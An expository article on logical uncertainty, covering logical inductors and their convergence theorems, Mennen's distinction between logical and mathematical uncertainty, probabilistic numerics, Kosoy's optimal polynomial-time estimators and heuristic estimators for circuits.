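A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it. Only unlimited gains count as exploitation, so a trader that happens to know the 10^100th digit of pi can still win a limited amount from a logical inductor. The criterion is therefore much weaker than the standard test for incoherence, which a reasoner fails as soon as a bookmaker knows a logical fact that the reasoner does not.

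### How an algorithm finds the prices

The prices depend on the traders' trades, which in turn depend on the prices. A self-referential sentence shows how this can go wrong. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. The trader is right to buy at 49 cents, because χ is then true, and right to sell at 50 cents, because χ is then false. No price stops it from trading.

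Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper on delayed answers, first suggested requiring continuity. A continuous trader cannot switch abruptly, so somewhere between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, it does neither. For example, a trader that buys 3 − 10p shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars buys one share at 20 cents, sells one at 40 cents and makes no trade at 30 cents. The same day, Garrabrant and Taylor showed that a program can always find prices that no continuous trader can exploit. They also checked that continuous traders are enough to enforce both of the original demands. Work over the next six months mostly tidied the theory.

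The published algorithm sets the prices for day n as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. Make copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The third trader with a budget of $2, for instance, has a weight of 1/32.
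4. Search for prices at which the large trader's trades that day gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

The proof that the search succeeds adjusts each price by the number of shares the large trader would buy at the current prices, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader is continuous, so is this adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader cannot make money, because it buys sentences only at $1 and sells them only at $0. Prices close enough to the fixed point allow a gain of at most 2^−n. A program can find such prices by trying one candidate after another, because only finitely many sentences are involved on any day.

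Over all days, the large trader can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The large trader would then gain without limit, because its other members together can lose at most $2. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long list of theorems about every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces it. Three of them meet the demands that had driven the earlier work. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a quickly computable sequence:

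- If every φ_n is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.
- If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p.
- For every single sentence φ, the prices P_n(φ) converge to a limit P_∞(φ), and P_∞ is coherent.

A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the axioms prove or disprove every sentence in it and the share of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out. This resembles the Benford paper's definition of an irreducible pattern, but it doesn't bound how fast the frequencies must converge, and it lets the rules use the market's prices as long as they depend on them continuously.

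The paper's example is the digits of pi at positions that grow as fast as the Ackermann function. If these digits are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved, the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the positions get further out. The price for each particular digit moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process reaches it.

The theorem about timely learning is a special case of the one about frequencies, since a list of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1. Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered and odd-numbered members of a quickly computable sequence each form one too, so the market must eventually learn at least two sentences a day. If the limits P_∞(φ_n) follow a quickly computable pattern, then for large n the price of φ_n stays close to the pattern from day n onwards.

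Another theorem shows that if PA proves that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of 3, even if nobody can yet tell which three are true. The same holds for every linear relation that a program can quickly write down. Every logical inductor is therefore inductively coherent. The contradictory scheme, which gave 99.9% to several digits at once, fails the criterion because a trader could keep selling all ten tickets.

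Logical induction also handles sentences like χ. If the nth sentence in a sequence states "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of it they will fall on.

### Complete theories as the end of learning

P_∞ is coherent, so by Gaifman's theorem it is a probability measure on the completions of PA. Research on logical uncertainty began with measures of this kind, and in logical induction one returns as the limit that the market's prices approach but never reach. It still has the old defect of assigning probability 1 to the true value of the 10^100th digit of pi, so only the daily prices express uncertainty about that digit. Demski's process and its later version reached a distribution of this kind by drawing theories at random, but the logical induction algorithm never draws a theory or assigns one a weight.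 Its prices converge to such a distribution because a trader could otherwise profit from their failure to do so.

The same method of proof also applies to sentences that PA leaves open. P_∞(φ) is above 0 unless PA refutes φ, and below 1 unless PA proves φ. The proof of the lower bound uses a trader with $1 that buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares without spending more than its dollar. As long as PA doesn't refute φ, φ is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1.

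If PA is consistent, P_∞ therefore assigns "PA is consistent" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. P_∞ fails Gaifman's condition because it gives some true Π1 sentences, including this one, a probability below 1. This is one of the two options that Sawin and Demski's theorem left open.

The lower bound is higher for simpler sentences. There is a constant C such that any sentence that the axioms do not refute has a limiting probability of at least C × 2^−L, where L is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. P_∞ also gives a positive probability to all the axioms of a theory being true together, even if there are infinitely many, as long as a program can list them and they are consistent with what the market already assumes. A market that starts from pure logic therefore gives PA a positive probability. Demski's prior, by contrast, had trouble with infinite lists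 of axioms.

Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom ψ gives a logical inductor for the old theory with ψ added. One can also start from pure logic and condition on one more of PA's axioms each day, which gives a logical inductor for PA. This market and one that had PA's axioms from the start both satisfy the logical induction criterion, but the theorem does not guarantee that they assign the same probabilities.

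### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

The limit also does what Solomonoff's prior was meant to do. The formal version of that prior is the *universal semimeasure* M, where M(σ) is the probability that a sequence begins with the string σ. (It is only a "semi" measure because some of the random programs behind it stop printing, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than M(σ).)

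To compare the two, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b_1, b_2, … to the language, each of which can be true or false and none of which appears in the axioms. The probability that P_∞ gives to the string 01101 is its probability for "b_2, b_3 and b_5 are true, and b_1 and b_4 are false". They prove that for some constant C > 0,

P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

If C were 1/1000, P_∞ would give every string at least a thousandth of the probability that M gives it. The total log loss of a predictor that used P_∞ would then be at most about ten bits higher than that of one that used M, however long the sequence. So a market whose only source of facts is a theorem prover ends with a prior suitable for predicting coin flips, weather or any other data recorded in the new symbols.

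No constant works in the opposite direction. Let the nth bit of a sequence stand for the truth value of the nth sentence of arithmetic. P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that describe completions of PA, but M gives this set probability 0. Because a program can approximate M from below, a positive probability under M would give random sampling some chance of producing a completion of PA, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to P_∞, which no program can approximate from below. The zero probability under M is also why conditioning Solomonoff's prior on more and more axioms of PA is not a good way to learn arithmetic. The probability of all the axioms so far tends to 0, so the ratios that define the conditional probabilities can become unstable.

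### What it costs

The algorithm is far too slow to use. On a day involving a hundred sentences, it may have to check as many as 2^100 worlds, or about 10^30, to test one candidate set of prices. It may also have to test a huge number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They present their result, like Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, as a theoretical ideal that practical methods might imitate.

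There is also no computable bound on how long learning takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for a day on which its price is too low for a theorem, according to the program's bounds. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. No algorithm can decide this for every sentence, so no such program exists.

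The prices are incoherent on every day, because each P_n is computable and Mercier and colleagues proved that no computable assignment of probabilities is coherent over PA. In the published algorithm this is easy to see, because on any day all but finitely many sentences have a price of 0, including almost all theorems. Conditional probabilities can look absurd as well. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent because the prices do not yet reflect how "and" works in this case, the usual formula gives A a probability of 1,200% given B. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 1.

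A market can meet the logical induction criterion despite any mistake that does not recur forever. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it would still be a logical inductor. It could therefore assign any probability to a claim about the 10^100th digit on the day someone asks. The theorem about frequencies only guarantees that such errors die out along a sequence of digits.

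Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit still applies. A logical inductor improves on Demski's approximation by guaranteeing something about the estimates it makes before the computations finish, but nobody can say in general on which day that guarantee begins to hold.

### Criticisms and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues say their theory leaves open how to choose what to think about, and that it helps with the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in facts it already has, but it "invents" theories by trying every efficient method in turn, which does not explain how a scientist arrives at a good theory.

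They also have no guarantee about questions that assume something false. Before 1994, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Early prices may support such answers, but P_∞ gives the falsehood probability 0, so the theorems about the limit do not help. This matters for decisions because a deterministic program choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, although its own code already implies which one it will take.

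In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) define a criterion of rationality for an agent that faces an endless series of choices, which may include bets on distant digits of pi or games against other programs. Each hypothesis recommends an option and estimates its reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations deliver at least the estimated reward. Such an agent learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payoff, so it would eventually pay about $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if a distant digit of pi is a 7. Because the agent learns from the rewards it receives, the criterion needs neither a deductive process nor a distribution over complete theories.

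Mathematicians and philosophers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses logical induction after FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with limited resources either finds the proof in time or does not, and logical induction offers a way to assign degrees of belief in between. Mercier and colleagues end their paper still looking for a computable probability function that learns logical facts without knowing all of them in advance. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. A logical inductor addresses the same need differently, by replacing the single function with a sequence of computable but incoherent functions whose limit is coherent but not computable.

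## Do sentences that no computation can settle need probabilities?

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, including those its axioms neither prove nor disprove. In 2018 Alex Mennen, writing for researchers in agent foundations, questioned whether probabilities for such sentences are useful. Mennen proposed keeping the term *logical uncertainty* for questions that a known procedure would settle given enough computing resources. Examples are whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes, and what the first digit of Graham's number is. A short rule defines Graham's number, but it is far too large to write out. Mennen used *mathematical uncertainty* for questions that no known procedure would settle.

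Mennen's examples of mathematical uncertainty are the Collatz and twin prime conjectures. A Collatz sequence starts with any positive whole number. Each later term is half the previous term if that term is even, or three times it plus 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

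Neither had been proved by the autumn of 2026. In late November, *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still used Collatz as an example of a problem that is easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on new mathematics, lists a computer-checked proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but describes the full conjecture as open.

Mathematicians working on the twin prime conjecture have shown that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than a fixed limit. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that this limit fell in 2026 from 246 to 240, then to 212 and 186. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who reached 186, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture is still far off. Even with a strong unproved assumption, the current method cannot bring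 the limit below 6.

A question can move from one side of Mennen's distinction to the other as people learn more. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, was mathematically uncertain until November 20, 2026. That day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof written with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. Lean's axioms had implied the hypothesis all along. Mennen's distinction therefore depends on what people know, whereas decidability depends only on the axioms.

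### What complete theories can offer

A distribution over the completions of PA cannot express doubt about the first digit of Graham's number, because PA proves what the digit is. Mennen thought mathematical uncertainty was different from doubt about such a computation. If PA neither proves nor disproves the Collatz conjecture, some completions contain it and others contain its negation, so a distribution over completions can give it a probability of 70%.

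The reasoner can also learn from some kinds of evidence. Mennen mentions physical experiments and human intuitions, treated as black boxes. Suppose a number theorist is four times as likely to believe a conjecture if it is true as if it is false. PA does not imply what the number theorist believes, so learning that they believe Collatz multiplies the odds by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, and raises the probability to about 90%.

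Checked examples have no such effect. Computers have confirmed Collatz for every starting number up to 2.36 × 10^21, but PA proves each of these results, so they had probability 1 from the start.

Mathematicians regard this checking as evidence, but it leaves the 70% unchanged. Mennen concluded that we can use ordinary probability theory for such questions, but that this doesn't mean we should.

Even the 70% is possible only if PA leaves Collatz open, and nobody knows whether it does. Someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis 95% in October 2026 was not describing a coherent distribution over the completions of Lean's axioms, because every such distribution gave it 100%. Complete theories can represent doubt about sentences that the axioms leave open, but mathematicians usually can't tell whether the sentence they doubt is one of these.

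A logical inductor's daily prices don't have this restriction, but Mennen pointed out that most of the theorems about them concern sequences of decidable sentences. For an undecidable sentence, the criterion requires little more than a coherent limit that is neither 0 nor 1, so many values are possible. Mennen also distrusted these prices because a logical inductor takes all its evidence from the proofs of one formal system, and no single system accounts for everything that counts as evidence in mathematics.

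### Does anything practical depend on them?

Mennen suspected that the wider sort of mathematical uncertainty has no practical use. Physics appears to be computable, meaning that a computer with enough time could simulate any physical process. If someone knows the relevant physical facts and is unsure what will happen only because they lack mathematical knowledge, some computation would supply the answer.

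Mennen's main example is cryptography. An eavesdropper who has intercepted a message can usually decrypt it by trying every key. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. The eavesdropper's doubt about the message is therefore logical uncertainty.

The cipher's designer seems to face a different sort of question, whether an efficient method of breaking it exists. Theorists ask this about keys of every length. They want to know whether a fast algorithm succeeds with a probability that does not fall to 0 as the keys get longer, and the usual axioms may not settle the question. Mennen replaces it with a question about the key lengths people actually use, such as whether any program of at most a million bits breaks 128-bit keys within 2^80 steps more than 1% of the time. There are roughly 10^301,030 such programs,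 and an extremely long but finite computation could test them all.

The bounded question is also closer to what the designer needs to know. An algorithm can be efficient in the theorists' sense and still be too slow at every length in use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logical problem. Since the hypothesis concerns how running time grows as problems get larger, its failure does not by itself weaken any particular 128-bit cipher.

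Mennen's argument works well for questions with a deadline, such as whether a cipher will stay unbroken for fifty years. It shows that a computation would answer them, but not that a reasoner who can't run the computation will estimate the answer equally well without opinions about general statements.

### Pricing only what a procedure can settle

Mennen suggested that it might make sense to give probabilities only to sentences that some proof system is known to resolve, such as claims about the outputs of programs known to halt. Logical induction would need one change, which is that trading in a sentence would begin only after the deductive process had released a proof that the sentence is resolvable. For the pi program, this means a proof that the program halts, which can be short even though the program takes a long time to run.

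The change brings no benefit on its own. Mennen hoped it would allow better algorithms, with computable bounds on how long they take to learn. Logical inductors cannot have such bounds in general, because a program could use them to decide which sentences are theorems. This problem does not arise for sentences known to be resolvable, because a program can already decide those by running the procedure that settles them.

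One bound is easy to get, because a reasoner can wait for the procedure to finish and then set the price to $0 or $1. A useful bound would have to guarantee sensible probabilities much earlier, and it would need some exceptions. For example, anyone can resolve "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by running the market and looking at the price, but every possible price is wrong by at least 50 cents.

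Mennen called asymptotic guarantees without computable bounds useless in practice, and saw no reason why a restricted reasoner could not do better. Apparently nobody has shown since then that one can. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's 2023 criterion does not use the deductive process, but its guarantees are also asymptotic.

### Do general statements earn their place?

A reader of Mennen's proposal objected that general statements speed up reasoning about particular ones. Suppose a program counts the orderings of 100 objects one by one, and someone wants to know the first digit of the total. The program would have to count to about 9.3 × 10^157. Anyone who knows that n objects have n! orderings can instead multiply the numbers from 1 to 100 and find that the digit is 9. The formula covers infinitely many values of n, so no one can confirm it by counting every case. The reader warned that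 a reasoner with such facts would outplay one without them.

Mennen replied that the claim for any particular n is resolvable, because one can count the orderings without knowing why the formula always holds. A restricted reasoner could therefore give a probability to "100 objects have 100! orderings". It might learn to trust such claims from small cases, where the counts are 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120, without assigning a probability to the formula for all n. The restriction would not exclude the general formula either, because the formula has a short proof and a sentence with a known proof is resolvable.

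An unproved general statement is a better test of the objection, and the Riemann hypothesis was one for most of its history. It implies that, for every x from 2,657 upwards, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln x / (8π). For x = 10^50, the estimate is about 9 × 10^47 and the error must be less than about 4.6 × 10^25. Counting the primes would show whether the error is that small, so the claim is resolvable, but nobody can count that far.

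In 2025, someone who was 95% sure of the hypothesis should have been at least 95% sure of this claim, and of the same claim for every other x. There was evidence for such confidence. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that by 2021 computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of the function's zeros, and that many published results assume it.

Mennen also replied to this stronger version. A system like logical induction combines many heuristics and gives more weight to the reliable ones. One heuristic could estimate how likely a general statement is to be true, and use the estimate to predict whether the statement has a reasonably short proof. A computation can settle whether a proof below a given length exists, so only that prediction would need a probability. Mennen accepted that designing a good heuristic might require thinking about how likely general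 statements are, but argued that these beliefs need not be probabilities, since nobody can settle a bet on a statement without a way to check it.

This is a large concession, because in the prime-counting example the 95% sets a minimum for the probabilities of resolvable claims, just as a probability would. The reader who raised the objection suggested a compromise that seems better than dropping general sentences. The reasoner would keep general sentences, but its performance guarantee would cover only claims such as "this program prints X in the first N steps".

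### Programs that may never halt

"This program halts" is a borderline case. For example, a program might search for a number other than 1, 2 and 4 whose Collatz sequence eventually returns to it. If such a number exists, the program finds it and halts, and the record of its run is a proof in PA that it halts. If no such number exists, the program runs forever, and PA may be unable to prove that it does.

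LessWrong defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the implications of beliefs, which would cover doubt about whether PA implies that the program halts. Mennen acknowledged that the term could include sentences that are resolvable if true, but chose to exclude them. These sentences cause many of the same difficulties as other undecidable sentences. No physical device seems able to complete an infinite computation, so a practical question about halting always has a time limit.

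Logical inductors show how much the time limit matters. For any quickly computable list of programs that never halt, and any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n increases. But if PA cannot refute "this program halts", the price of "this program halts" does not approach 0.

Suppose the price of "this program halts" settles at 5 cents for a program that never halts. For every number k, PA proves that the program does not halt within k steps, so the 5 cents belong to completions of PA in which it halts after one of the extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. No one could observe such a run, which supports Mennen's view that the leftover doubt has no practical use. Removing the doubt for every such program would also have a drawback, since by Sawin and Demski's theorem a prior that a program can approximate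 would then have to give probability 0 to some true Π2 sentences.

### The case for keeping the probabilities

The sentences that PA leaves open can be about everyday facts as well as infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols for recording data, and if one of them stands for "it will rain tomorrow", PA can neither prove nor refute it. A market that priced only sentences proved to be resolvable would never price this one. Looking out of the window could count as a procedure for resolving it, but the restriction would then need a rule about observations as well as proofs. Logical inductors can learn from data because they keep the probabilities of such open sentences away from 0 and 1.

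Bets on undecidable sentences can have a guaranteed minimum value when combined. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the two sentences is true in every completion, so the shares are worth at least $10 together, even though no proof will ever show which sentence pays. Prices for undecidable sentences can therefore contain mistakes that a trader can exploit.

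An older argument comes from Gödel, who wrote in 1947 that mathematicians might have to accept a new axiom because of its many verifiable consequences, much as physicists accept a well-established theory. "PA is consistent" is a small example. PA cannot prove this sentence, but the sentence implies "PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than 10^100 symbols", and the same claim for every other length. Each of these claims is resolvable because there are only finitely many proofs to check, though nobody could finish checking them. A reasoner that gives "PA is consistent" a probability of 99%, and sees the implication, has reason to give each claim at least 99% straight away. A logical inductor would come to trust the claims on such a list even without the general sentence, but nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

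## Can uncertainty about computations be stated without logical sentences?

Mennen wanted to assign probabilities only to questions that a computation can settle. Such questions may not need a logical language. For example, a sentence of arithmetic is only one way to write the question "What does this program print?" In 2016 Soares argued that logical sentences were still practical to use because mathematics already has many methods for handling them, and logic is its main tool for claims like "this program outputs 7". He said MIRI would be happy to use better tools as they became available, and he did not expect practical AI systems to be based on logic.

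Statisticians and numerical analysts had reached the same question separately, in work now called *probabilistic numerics*. Suppose a program can calculate the height of a curve at any point between 0 and 1, and someone wants to know the area under the curve. The program determines the area, but someone who has calculated only eleven evenly spaced heights is still unsure of it. Probabilistic numerics starts with a distribution over curves and treats each calculated height as an observation. One common choice is Brownian motion, a random path whose height typically changes by about 1 over the whole interval. The expected area is then the trapezium rule's estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which falls to 0.003 with 101 heights. The method doesn't use logical sentences, but it relies on nearby heights being similar, so it doesn't help with distant digits of pi.

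### Functions and inputs in place of sentences

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016; later version co-authored with Alexander Appel) offers a more general alternative. It opens with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers odds of ten to one that the number is composite. Neither person can factor it in their head. A random number of this size has about a 6% chance of being prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 and brings it to about 22%. At ten to one, betting that it is prime is worthwhile. The bettor would have lost, since the number is 271 × 28,099, but about 22% of similar numbers are prime.

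In Kosoy's theory, the object of belief is a function together with a rule for which inputs turn up. An *estimation problem* has two parts:

- a function f that assigns a number within fixed limits to each input x, which is a string of bits (for a yes-or-no question, f(x) is 1 or 0);
- a distribution D_k over inputs for each size k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

An estimator P receives k and x and has to finish in time polynomial in k. P is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

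average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where the averages are over inputs from D_k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every d. The definition needs the allowance ε because Q could contain a finite list of ready-made answers. P's error doesn't have to approach 0, but no efficient program may do noticeably better.

Squared error connects this definition with ordinary probability. Suppose someone draws a playing card and reveals only its suit. The average value of the cards in that suit has the lowest average squared error of any guess at the card's value that depends only on the suit. Statisticians call this average a conditional expectation. Kosoy replaces "depends only on the suit" with "a program can compute it in polynomial time", so limited computing time takes the place of missing information.

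For pi, D_k could pick a random decimal place between the 10^k-th and the 10^(k+1)-th, and f could be 1 if the digit there is a 7 and 0 otherwise. No known method finds such a digit in polynomial time. If one digit in ten is a 7, always answering 0.1 gives an average squared error of 0.09, compared with about 0.9 for always answering 0.999. Always answering 0.1 is optimal if no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, but nobody has proved that none can.

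### Testing the errors for patterns

Equivalently, an estimator P is good if no test detects a pattern in its errors. A *test* is any polynomial-time program S that receives the input and P's estimate and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The test detects a pattern if the average of (P − f) × S stays away from 0. For example, if S always outputs 1, this average is how much P overestimates f overall.

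Suppose the average is 0.1 for some test S. Subtracting 0.1 × S from P then changes the average squared error by −2 × 0.1 × 0.1 plus at most 0.1², so the error falls by at least 0.01. In general, a pattern of size c allows an improvement of at least c², so an optimal estimator can leave only patterns of size √ε or less. To make the correction, a program needs the sign and rough size of the pattern at each k. Kosoy's proof supplies these as *advice*, a short extra string that depends on k but not on the input.

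Conversely, if no test finds a pattern in P's errors, no rival estimator Q can do noticeably better than P. Q's average squared error equals P's average squared error, plus the average of (Q − P)², plus twice the average of (Q − P)(P − f). The second term can't be negative, and the last is close to 0 because Q − P is itself a test, up to a constant factor.

These tests resemble the quick programs that select sentences in the definition of an irreducible pattern, but they can also use the estimates. One test outputs 1 whenever P's estimate is between 70% and 80%. Under some conditions on advice, Kosoy uses such tests to prove that the answer is "yes" for between 70% and 80% of those inputs, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the share of all inputs with estimates in this range. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 1.4 percentage points when half the inputs are in the range and 10 points when only 1%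 are.

### A hard yes-or-no question

A reader of Kosoy's 2015 draft worried that the theory might cover no interesting problems and asked for an example like calculating digits of pi. The 2016 paper gives an example that relies on an assumption from cryptography. It uses a *one-way function* g, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and this g also never gives two inputs the same output.

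1. Choose two random strings of k bits, x and y.
2. Reveal g(x) and y.
3. Ask whether x has an odd number of 1s in the places where y has a 1.

If x is 1011 and y is 0110, only the second and third places count. The digits of x in those places are 0 and 1, so the answer is "yes".

The revealed information determines the answer, because only one x has that value of g(x). But by a theorem of cryptography, an efficient program that answered correctly noticeably more than half the time could be used to reverse g efficiently. The answer is "yes" almost exactly half the time, and an estimator that always outputs 1/2 has an average squared error of 0.25.

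Kosoy proves that this estimator is optimal. Suppose another estimator had a mean squared error of 0.24. A program that answered "yes" with the probability that estimator gives would be wrong at most √0.24, or 49%, of the time. It would therefore be right at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the theorem. So if g is one-way, no estimator with limited time can improve on 1/2.

The same method gives other probabilities. With two independent puzzles, both answers are "yes" a quarter of the time. Kosoy shows that when the inputs are suitably independent, the product of two optimal estimators is optimal for the combined question. Always answering 1/4 is therefore optimal here, with an error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for always answering 1/2.

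### When does an optimal estimator exist?

Showing that a particular estimator is optimal is usually difficult, because it means proving that no efficient program does better. Kosoy therefore also proves existence theorems that don't require knowing the best probabilities. These theorems add a second parameter, the time allowed, and loosen the requirement on ε, which only has to vanish on a weighted average over time limits.

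The first theorem applies to every estimation problem, including the one about digits of pi, if estimators may use advice whose length grows with the logarithm of the parameters. The advice is the best short program for each size and time limit. Finding it may take enormous computing power, and for some problems no program can find it. Kosoy suggests thinking of advice as slow preparation for an estimator that then answers quickly.

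The second theorem requires a way to generate questions along with their answers. For example, factoring a product of two large primes is hard, but a program can easily choose the primes first, multiply them and record whether the smaller one ends in 3. The recorded answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Kosoy's estimator generates many such examples, runs every short program on them, and uses the program with the lowest total squared error to answer the real question. With programs of at most 10 bits, that means 2,047 programs and 10,000 examples, or about 20 million runs. If the generator needs no advice, the estimator doesn't either. But no one knows how to generate random places in pi along with their digits faster than by computing the digits.

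Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose each size has only one question, such as whether the 10^k-th digit of pi is a 7. At each k, either "always yes" or "always no" is right. An optimal estimator has to be nearly as accurate as both at every size, so its error must approach 0. Always answering 10% doesn't achieve this, and no estimator does unless a polynomial-time program can find these digits.

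The Benford test uses this kind of list, with one question for each n. A logical inductor can learn the frequency because a trader can exploit it only by winning repeatedly across many questions. Kosoy's condition applies to each size separately, so it makes 10% the right answer only if there are many possible inputs at each size.

### What takes the place of possible worlds?

Kosoy's theory replaces complete theories with the inputs a program might have received. None of these inputs is contradictory, and every digit of pi has its true value whichever one the program receives. A 10% probability that a digit of pi is 7 means that the program can't distinguish that digit's position from a large group of positions where one digit in ten is a 7.

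Some familiar rules of probability still hold. If two yes-or-no functions are never both 1 for the same input, the sum of their optimal estimators is optimal for "one or the other". Kosoy also proves that two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, whereas neither coherence alone nor the logical induction criterion determines the probabilities this closely. The sum rule and this result together imply that the estimates for the ten possible digits at a random place add up to nearly 1 for most places.

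Conditioning restricts the set of inputs. Suppose someone learns that at least one of the two puzzles has the answer "yes". That condition has probability 3/4, and the first answer is "yes" with probability 1/2, so the conditional probability that the first answer is "yes" is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Kosoy proves that this ratio of estimators is optimal for the inputs that meet the condition, as long as those inputs are not too rare.

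The estimator also gives 2/3 when both answers are "no". If the estimated probability of the condition is never too close to 0, every other optimal estimator for the conditional problem must nearly agree with it on average, even over inputs that don't meet the condition. Some questions about what would follow from a false assumption therefore have a definite answer. Garrabrant and colleagues had no such guarantee for logical inductors.

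However, a single sentence no longer has a probability of its own. Someone who asks about the 10^100th digit must first say which other positions they could have asked about instead. The exact choice often matters little, because an estimator that is optimal for randomly chosen positions is also optimal for even positions, or for any other group that an efficient program can recognise, unless the group is too small.

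Restricting uncertainty to computations also excludes general statements. Kosoy's examples are the claim that no odd perfect numbers exist and the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. The reason for excluding them is close to Mennen's, that a bet on such a claim might never be settled. Kosoy grants that logic can express far more, but says the earlier constructions were either much further from realistic algorithms or had much weaker properties.

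### Estimating an output from a program's structure

The estimators in Kosoy's existence theorems come from searching through programs, not from studying how f works. People often make estimates by studying the structure of a problem. For example, to estimate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime when x is near N, they assume the two events are independent and multiply the usual estimate of 1/ln N for each number, which gives about 1/(ln N)². Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call for a general theory of such reasoning. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), names a 2012 piece by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier work.

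The assumption is only a default. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and other known relationships raises the estimate for twin primes by about 30%. Without correction, the same default applied to x and x + 1 would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, even though one number in each pair is even.

Christiano and colleagues object that earlier systems, including Demski's prior and logical induction, would not automatically become more confident in the twin prime conjecture after seeing this argument, and could only learn from experience that such arguments tend to be right. The three researchers want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. It is similar to a proof checker, but it gives an estimate even when no argument is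 conclusive.

They suggest starting with simple circuits. The following circuit gives the same figures as their worked example. It takes three random bits, a, b and c, and computes:

- u, which is 1 if a or b is 1;
- v, which is 1 if b or c is 1;
- w, which is 1 if exactly one of a and c is 1.

One gate outputs 1 if u and w are both 1, and another does so if v and w are both 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the two gates does. This happens for two of the eight possible inputs (100 and 001), so the true probability is 0.25. A heuristic estimator could approach this figure in stages:

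| Connections taken into account | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47 |
| Both gates use w | 1/2 × 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 0.19 |
| Also, u and v both use b | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, or about 0.13 |
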